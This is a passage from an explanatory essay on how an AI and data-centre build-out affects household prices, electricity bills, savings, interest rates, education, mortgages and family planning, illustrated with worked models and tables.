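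The rise in the average price overstates how much more a given phone costs, because the average also goes up when cheap models leave the market. If 60% of the phones under $100 disappeared and nothing else changed, the average price would rise by about 7%, roughly a quarter of the total increase. People who can afford only a $90 phone lose the most. IDC expects sales in emerging markets to fall by over 20% and Apple's shipments to fall by only 1.3%.

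Computer parts show the price rise more directly. A shop manager in Hong Kong told AFP that 16 gigabytes of memory used to cost HK$300 to HK$400 and now costs HK$1,500, and that business has halved (*AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*, 2026). Computer prices have risen less because memory is only one part of a computer. TechRadar's *Experts warn PC prices could rise even more in 2026* reported that many manufacturers expected to charge 15–20% more from the second half of the year. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (2026) reported that electronics prices were rising sharply for holiday shoppers by late November.

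Small manufacturers are less able to absorb the cost. Memory now makes up 60% of the phone maker Fairphone's materials cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. If Fairphone's memory costs rose fourfold, in line with IDC's figure, then memory used to be about 27% of the total, and the materials for a phone now cost about 80% more.

The effect on cars is less clear. Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* lists them among products that have become more expensive, while AFP in August said only that they could be next. If a $40,000 car contained $100 of memory, a fourfold rise in memory prices would add less than 1% to its cost. A chip shortage would do more harm. During the 2021 shortage, carmakers had to stop production lines, and used-car prices in the United States rose by more than a third in a year.

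In June 2026 a coalition of American trade associations representing carmakers, telephone companies, retailers and makers of medical devices urged the Trump administration to address the shortage, CSIS reports.

CSIS cites forecasts that the memory shortage could last through at least 2027, since a new factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start up. IDC expects supply to stabilise in 2028. But Samsung's chief financial officer told investors that the shortage would probably deepen in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028.

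So far the forecasts have been too optimistic. In its early pessimistic scenario, IDC projected that phone shipments would fall by 5.2% in 2026. By February IDC (2026) expected a fall of 12.9%, and by August 16.7%. But past memory shortages have often ended in gluts, as in 2019 and 2023, so prices could drop sharply if spending on AI slowed just as the new factories opened.

### Electricity bills

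Data centres can push household electricity bills in either direction. The price a household pays is roughly

p = F/Q + w

where F is the yearly cost of power lines and other fixed items, Q is the amount of electricity sold and w is the wholesale price. A new data centre raises Q, which spreads the fixed costs over more sales. But it can also raise w, if the grid has to use more expensive power plants, and F, if the grid needs new lines. The table shows an invented utility whose sales grow by 10%.

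| Situation | Fixed costs, cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) | Wholesale price | Household price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the data centre | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Wholesale price also rises 10% | 7.3 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| Total fixed costs also rise 12.5% | 8.2 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Researchers who have tried to isolate the effect of data centres disagree about whether they raise or lower electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres lowered American household electricity prices by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states with more and fewer data centres could mislead, because developers may choose places where electricity is already cheap. The study therefore uses the number of miles of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic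 cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more planned miles attracted more data centres, and a plan that old should have little other effect on today's electricity prices.

Two other studies found small increases. *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of utilities from 2010 to 2024. The effect reached 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, but cooperatives had no increase. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them, by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers attribute about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to new data centres, or $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month.

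Most of the recent increase in bills therefore has other causes. Watten and colleagues note that prices in California rose 40% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfires. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet".

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that data centres had raised American wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% by 2025 and will have raised them by 12.3% by 2028. Wholesale power makes up about half of the household price, so a 12.3% rise would add about 6% to household bills if fixed costs per kWh stayed the same.

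Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* that, in one representative case, 371 announced projects would add 1.64 cents per kWh in Texas. That is $16.40 a month for the same home, almost ten times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. But announced projects are an unreliable guide to what will be built, because companies often apply in several places without intending to build in all of them, as Kay, Kilian and Taylor point out in *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*.

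Electricity accounts for only 1.27% of American consumer spending, so a 10% price rise would cost the average household about 0.13% of its budget. Poorer households spend a larger share on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), two Cornell researchers calculated that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025, and that residents paid most of the rest. The costs that data centres did not pay average about $39 a year per American household, but CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households bear the heaviest burden.

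Memory prices have risen far more than electricity prices, largely because data centres take about 70% of the world's memory but used only about 5% of American electricity in 2024. If investors suddenly wanted a large share of all steel, power and construction work, the prices of these would probably rise more as memory prices have. A gradual build-out would give suppliers time to expand, which most power companies have had so far.

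### What could stay expensive

Some prices would keep rising even after the build-out. Suppose a factory worker and a nursery teacher both earn $20 an hour. Better machines let the factory worker produce five times as much, and competition between employers raises factory pay to $60. The nursery has to pay about $60 too, or its staff will leave, even though each teacher still looks after the same number of children. A television that took ten hours of work now takes two, so its labour cost falls from $200 to $120, while the cost of an hour of the teacher's time rises from $20 to $60.

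This is how cost disease affects buyers. A parent whose pay has also tripled can still buy an hour of childcare with an hour's wages, and televisions have become much more affordable. But someone on a fixed pension is worse off if they need a carer.

Binder agrees that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. But cost disease depends on carers having other well-paid jobs to choose from. If machines did every other job and wages collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios, human care would become cheap, which would mainly benefit people who own machines. Care would also get cheaper if families accepted robots for part of it.

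Land could also absorb gains by rising in price. Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for the building and half for the plot. If robots cut the cost of building by 80% and the plot's price stays the same, the house costs $240,000. But if buyers' incomes triple and they bid up the plot in proportion, the house costs $640,000. The buyers are richer, but much of their gain goes to whoever already owned the land.

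There is some historical evidence for both outcomes. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) found that house prices in 14 rich countries barely changed after inflation between 1870 and the mid-twentieth century, a period when railways and other new transport opened up plenty of land. Prices then rose strongly, and more expensive land accounted for about 80% of the increase up to 2012. Driverless cars could open up more land again, and robots could build taller blocks where planning rules allow. But no technology can produce more homes beside a particular park, or give everyone a place at the most prestigious university.

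### Digital services arrive first

More than a billion people use AI, while Waymo's driverless cars give a little over half a million rides a week, or about one for every 2,000 AI users. To give a billion people one ride a week each, Waymo would have to double its service 11 times, which would take 11 years at one doubling a year. Ten companies of Waymo's size would still each need between seven and eight doublings.

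Chatbots can add users more easily than self-driving taxi services can add rides. A new chatbot user needs only a phone and a small share of a server, while more rides require more cars, more charging depots, and permission from each place the cars drive in. But digital services still depend on physical goods. If phones under $100 are no longer sold, some people in poor countries might be unable to use AI at all.

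### One household's budget

The table follows an imaginary household that rents its home and spends $50,000 a year. "Care" covers childcare, health care and care for elderly relatives, and "advice" covers services such as tax preparation, legal letters and tutoring. The third-year figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument. They show what the same purchases would cost, excluding ordinary inflation.

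| | Today | Sudden transition, third year | Gradual transition, third year | Once robots are plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | $20,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | Buildings cheaper, good locations more expensive |
| Food | $9,000 | $9,450 | $9,000 | Cheaper |
| Energy | $4,000 | $5,200 | $4,120 | Cheaper |
| Care | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,120 | Depends on wages and on what robots can do |
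| Devices | $2,500 | $3,750 | $3,125 | Much cheaper |
| Advice | $2,500 | $500 | $1,250 | Almost free |
| Total | $50,000 | $52,900 | $49,615 | |

Advice gets cheaper first at either speed, because AI can already provide much of it through a phone. Even free advice would cut this budget by only 5%. But families that could never afford a lawyer or a tutor now have something close to one, a larger benefit that the budget doesn't include.

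In a sudden transition, devices, energy and housing all become more expensive at about the same time, and the household pays almost 6% more. If it owned its home and had a fixed-rate mortgage, its housing costs would hardly change and it would pay only about 2% more. The price of care stays level in this example because factories compete for carers, but laid-off office workers looking for care jobs offset this. Electricity output is the slowest to expand in Binder's model, so devices would probably become cheap again before energy did.

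In a gradual transition, shortages tend to affect one good at a time, as with computer memory in 2026, and each can end before the next begins. The lasting price increases are in care and well-located land, driven over decades by cost disease and rising incomes. Manufactured goods slowly get cheaper, and households may never notice a boom.

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of wealthy Americans would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. World output is now about $15,000 per person, so a tenfold rise would bring it to roughly $150,000.

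Raising consumption tenfold may take more than ten times today's output, because a fast-growing economy uses much of its output to build more machines. If it consumed only half of its output, instead of today's four-fifths, it would need 16 times today's output. Binder expects such an economy to double every 20 months, so reaching that level would take only about 14 months longer. He thinks the world could get there within a decade or so of full automation, but that whether the machines built houses and hospitals or weapons would depend on politics.

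## Saving, studying and family plans under uncertainty

If everyone could live like a wealthy American, people would have little need for private pensions. But if wages collapsed and only the owners of machines grew rich, a household might depend mainly on its savings for income. A 35-year-old deciding how much to save for retirement has to allow for both possibilities, as well as for a future much like the present.

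### When savings matter and when they do not

| Future | Value of a dollar saved today |
| --- | --- |
| A catastrophe kills most people or destroys the economy | None |
| Machines produce abundance and everyone gets a share | Very little, because people without savings also live well |
| AI changes the economy slowly | About the same as in the past |
| Wages collapse and the gains go to the owners of capital | More than usual, because savings replace pay and may earn high returns |

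Rapid growth could lead to either shared abundance or a collapse in wages, so a household cannot use a growth forecast alone to decide whether to save. It also has to guess who will own the machines and how governments will tax them.

Returns on savings could be very high. In Korinek and Suh's example, an economy close to full automation grows 18% a year. An investment that grew at that rate would turn $10,000 into about $52,000 in ten years, compared with $13,400 at 3%.

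Maresca (2025) models how households might prepare for transformative AI in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, AI takes over workers' jobs, and the households that are wealthiest when it arrives control most of the machine labour. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, even if productive capital earns less in the meantime. Interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough.

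### Yaari's uncertain lifetime

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how people should save if they do not know how long they will live. Future spending benefits only someone who is still alive to enjoy it, so Yaari multiplied its value by the chance of surviving that long:

total value = ∫ S(t) e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is spending at time t, u is the satisfaction it brings, ρ is ordinary impatience and S(t) is the chance of being alive at time t. If the risk of death is constant at h per year, then S(t) = e^(−ht), and multiplying this by the discount factor e^(−ρt) gives e^(−(ρ+h)t). The risk of death therefore has the same effect on a spending plan as extra impatience.

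The formula works for any event that makes savings irrelevant, including the arrival of shared abundance. With a 3% yearly chance of such an event, the probability that savings still matter after 35 years is e^(−0.03 × 35), or 35%.

| Yearly chance that savings stop mattering | Still matter after 10 years | After 20 years | After 35 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 3% | 74% | 55% | 35% |
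| 5% | 61% | 37% | 17% |
| 10% | 37% | 14% | 3% |

Yaari also showed that annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives, can cancel out the effect of an uncertain lifetime. The insurer keeps the savings of buyers who die early and uses them to pay the others a higher return. Annuities cannot offset the risk of a global catastrophe in this way, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

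The yearly chance in this calculation should be lower than the chance that AGI arrives, because AGI that took people's jobs without sharing the gains would make savings more valuable. The risk that savings stop mattering may also be temporary. Someone who sees a 30% chance of this happening in the next ten years and none after that should put the chance that savings will matter in 35 years at 70%.

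### Cutting retirement savings in proportion

One rule of thumb from online discussions of AI is to save in proportion to the chance that savings will matter. Someone who puts that chance at 50% would save half as much as usual.

A simple example shows that this usually cuts too much. A person earns $100,000 in the first of two periods and nothing in the second, and savings earn no interest. If p is the chance that savings will matter, the person chooses savings s to get the largest value of

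u(100,000 − s) + p u(s)

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, which means that every 1% rise in spending brings the same extra satisfaction. At the best choice, the last dollar is worth as much in either period, so 1/(100,000 − s) = p/s, and

s = 100,000 × p / (1 + p)

If savings are certain to matter, the person saves $50,000. If there is a one-half chance that they will matter, the person saves $33,333. Savings fall by a third rather than half because saving less makes retirement poorer, which makes each dollar saved more valuable.

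People who strongly dislike low consumption should cut their savings even less. Economists measure this dislike with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. The general solution replaces p with p^(1/γ).

| Chance that savings matter | Savings under the rule, compared with normal | Best choice if γ = 1 | If γ = 2 | If γ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
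| 35% | 35% | 52% | 74% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 48% | 72% |

The rule is more accurate in some realistic cases. With logarithmic utility, a person who works for 40 years and is retired for 20 should save 40% less in response to a 50% chance. If the person in the two-period example also gets a state pension of $20,000, the best amount to save falls from $40,000 to $20,000, which matches the rule exactly.

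More seriously, the rule ignores futures in which savings matter more than usual. Suppose a person expects to earn $50,000 in the second period and would normally save $25,000. Now suppose there is a one-third chance each that savings become irrelevant, that nothing changes and that the second income disappears. With logarithmic utility, the best amount to save rises to about $31,600, but the rule would cut savings to $16,700. The rule's proposer made an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, but that could include a large share of office workers.

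### Elon Musk's advice and a reply

In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and that he expects everyone eventually to have an income that buys whatever they want. He admitted he is more optimistic than most people.

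In a reply republished by Advisor Perspectives, the Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager argues that if AI turns out like railways or electricity, growth will not jump and people will need savings as before. If it transforms the whole economy, people may live longer and need money for more years, and human carers may become more expensive. If it disappoints, share prices could fall and take years to recover. Schrager agrees that nobody would need savings if AI killed everyone, but considers that too unlikely to guide a retirement plan.

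Schrager's reply leaves out the strongest reason to save, which is that wages might collapse. Musk's forecast depends on politics as well as technology, because somebody would have to pay everyone that income.

Following Musk's advice not to save for retirement is riskier than ignoring it. Saving $500 a month for 20 years at 3% above inflation builds up about $160,000. If Musk is right, the saver has given up $500 a month of spending unnecessarily, but if he is wrong, someone who took his advice reaches retirement without the $160,000. Many people would be in trouble much sooner. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses.

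### Interest rates as a signal

Investors who expected savings to stop mattering would not lend money cheaply for 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that expectations of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now, and people who expect to die see no reason to lend. In the simplest model,

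r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The risk of extinction adds to impatience, ρ, as in Yaari's formula. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Most investors are unsure, so the effect should be smaller. The table shows the same model applied to a ten-year bond when there is some chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% in five years.

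| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to test the link between real interest rates and growth. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, and survey data from 89 countries was consistent with this. But none of these countries had growth anywhere near 30% a year.

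Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023. They observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 as evidence against early AGI.

That rate has since almost doubled. It reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the United States reintroduced 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 2010, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% within ten days in November. It was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). In the model above, a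 rate of 2.95% would imply a 12% chance of explosive growth if the rate would otherwise be 2%, but zero chance if it would otherwise be 3%.

Analysts disagree about how much AI has contributed to the rise. The Dutch bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term American yields to AI, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). ING attributes 70% of that fifth, or about 14% of the whole increase, to expected productivity growth. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank also thinks investors may expect a productivity boom.

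Borrowing by technology companies and the US government could explain much of the rest. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice their total for 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of output.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits rather than AI for pushing up long-term yields. AI shares fell after the November elections because investors feared stricter rules for data centres. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen too, but they did not. This evidence covers only one week, and stricter rules may not change how much growth investors expect 20 years from now.

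Investors' reactions to new AI models do not fit the simple theory either. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

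In the simplest model, this means that a typical release made investors expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. We cannot tell from bond prices whether that outcome would be good or bad because, as Andrews and Farboodi point out in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), savings are equally irrelevant after a catastrophe and in a world without scarcity. Investors may instead have expected faster growth, with most of the gains going to wealthy people who save a lot and whose demand for safe bonds would push yields down.

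Uncertainty can lower interest rates too. Chow and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes the variance of growth:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

With σ at one half, raising expected growth from 1% to 3% adds 4 points to the interest rate. But raising the standard deviation of growth from zero to 15 points would take 4.5 points off the rate, because people would save more in case things went badly. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that people may also save more as a precaution if the gains from AI go to a small group.

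In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker (2025) adds that people might save more if they expected much better things to buy later. A 60-year-old might well save for a future treatment that adds ten healthy years.

Real interest rates near 3% are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth or catastrophe is close. But there are so many competing explanations for the level of rates that it is little help in judging whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%.

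Higher rates make saving more worthwhile. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds in August at a real yield of 2.973%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). If the buyer can reinvest the interest at the same rate, $1,000 will grow to about $2,370 in today's money by 2056. At the 2023 rate of 1.6%, it would grow to only about $1,600, so people now need to save a third less for the same retirement.

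Long-term bonds are a poor way to prepare for explosive growth. If real rates rose from 3% to 6%, a 30-year bond would lose about 41% of its market value and a five-year bond about 13%. Someone who lost their job and had to sell before maturity would bear that loss.

### Study and careers

Mathematicians are among the first professionals whose long-term plans AI has upset. In October 2026, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions. The results in the table come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

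| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a permanent academic job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Many use AI anyway because they fear falling behind. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of respondents pay $200 a month of their own money for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

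The survey probably overstates how many mathematicians will leave because of AI. According to DeepTech, it began as a questionnaire for a letter to one department about the problems AI was causing, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also counted how many people thought their chances had fallen but didn't measure by how much, so a fall from 30% to 25% counted the same as one from 90% to 10%.

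Most mathematicians left academia even before AI could do research. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that 53% leave at the end of their doctorate and only 30% get a permanent academic post. The answers were given before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may now be worse.

Career advice goes out of date quickly in such conditions, while a doctorate usually takes four to six years. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by a doctoral student, told others in March not to worry too much, but warned that this advice might be wrong by the time they read it.

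In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to change mathematicians' work rather than make them obsolete. They want universities to judge candidates more on talks, discussions and oral exams, and less on published papers. This would reward understanding that students can build with or without AI, but universities might still employ fewer mathematicians than before.

Whether a course pays off depends on how long its benefits last. The table compares two imaginary courses. A four-year degree costs $160,000, including lost pay, and then raises earnings by $20,000 a year. A one-year course costs $40,000 and then raises earnings by $10,000 a year. In both cases the extra earnings last 40 years unless AI permanently ends them sooner, which could happen in any year.

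| Yearly chance that the extra earnings disappear | Expected extra earnings from the degree (cost $160,000) | From the one-year course (cost $40,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| 3% | $403,000 | $221,000 |
| 8% | $159,000 | $102,000 |
| 15% | $59,000 | $48,000 |

At a yearly risk of 3%, the degree returns two and a half times its cost. It breaks even at about 8%, while the short course remains worthwhile even at 15%. The calculation leaves out interest and the enjoyment of studying, and it assumes that students could otherwise find work. If employers stop hiring young people in a field, as they have begun to do in some jobs exposed to AI, students give up less pay by studying for a year.

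### Mortgages

A mortgage commits the borrower to payments for up to 30 years from an income that may not last. The US government paid 5.295% to borrow for 30 years in late November 2026, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), and homebuyers generally pay more. At 7%, a $300,000 loan costs about $2,000 a month. Early payments go mostly to interest, so after five years the borrower still owes $282,000.

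A borrower who lost a job in a sudden transition would have to keep paying, sell or default. Selling could be difficult in a town where AI had put many people out of work at once. A mortgage that needs two full salaries is therefore risky, especially if both partners do similar office work.

A fixed interest rate protects the borrower in most other cases. If expectations of fast growth drove mortgage rates up to 10%, the payment on a new $300,000 loan would be about $2,630 a month, but existing fixed-rate borrowers would still pay $2,000. Inflation would make their payments easier to afford if their wages kept up with prices. Owners would also gain if land in good locations became more expensive, while tenants would pay higher rents.

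### Children and health

An uncertain future is a weaker reason to put off having a child than to put off saving for retirement, because parents get most of what they value about having children while raising them, whereas a pension is useful only in retirement. But raising a child makes a household less able to cope with losing an income, so parents need larger cash reserves.

Couples who delay having children in the hope of better fertility treatment are taking a risk. Some people who expect rapid medical progress advise them not to hurry, because treatment should be much better in the 2030s. But medical trials take years even if AI designs treatments quickly, and current treatment works far less often at older ages. In the United States, about half of IVF attempts by women under 35 using their own eggs lead to a birth, compared with a few percent for women over 42. If the breakthrough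 never came, a couple who had waited would have a lower chance of having a child than if they had tried earlier.

Protecting one's health could become less or more valuable, depending on what happens. With a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe, someone who would otherwise live another 45 years can expect to live only about 25, which makes distant health benefits less valuable. But if treatments could slow ageing, someone killed in a motorcycle crash at 35 could lose a century of life instead of 45 years. Exercise, sleep and giving up smoking are sensible either way, because they bring benefits within months or a few years.

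### Choices that suit both speeds

| Choice | In a sudden transition | In a gradual transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for six months of expenses | Buys time after a layoff | Covers repairs, illness or a change of job |
| Retirement savings that allow early withdrawals | Can replace lost pay | Keep growing until retirement |
| Shares in many companies and countries | Give the owner some of the gains from automation | Earn ordinary returns |
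| Short courses, or degrees useful in several jobs | Can pay off before the job market changes again | Keep skills up to date |
| A fixed-rate mortgage that one income can cover | Survives one layoff and a rise in interest rates | Works like any other mortgage |

Early access to savings matters because nobody knows whether they will need the money in 2030 or 2060. In the United States, people can withdraw what they paid into a Roth IRA, a kind of retirement account, at any time without tax or penalty, but this doesn't apply to the investment gains.

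Shares are the least certain choice in the table. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, so share prices could rise or fall. Owning shares in many companies at least avoids the need to guess which ones will benefit.

Other choices make sense in only one kind of future. Saving nothing works only if abundance or catastrophe arrives before retirement. Borrowing heavily for a long degree that leads to a single occupation works only if that occupation survives for at least a decade or so.

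Households cannot save enough to cover the worst cases. In Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario, wages stay at about 36% of today's level for roughly six years, so a worker loses almost four years of today's pay. Someone who put aside a tenth of their income would need almost 40 years to save that much, not counting investment returns.
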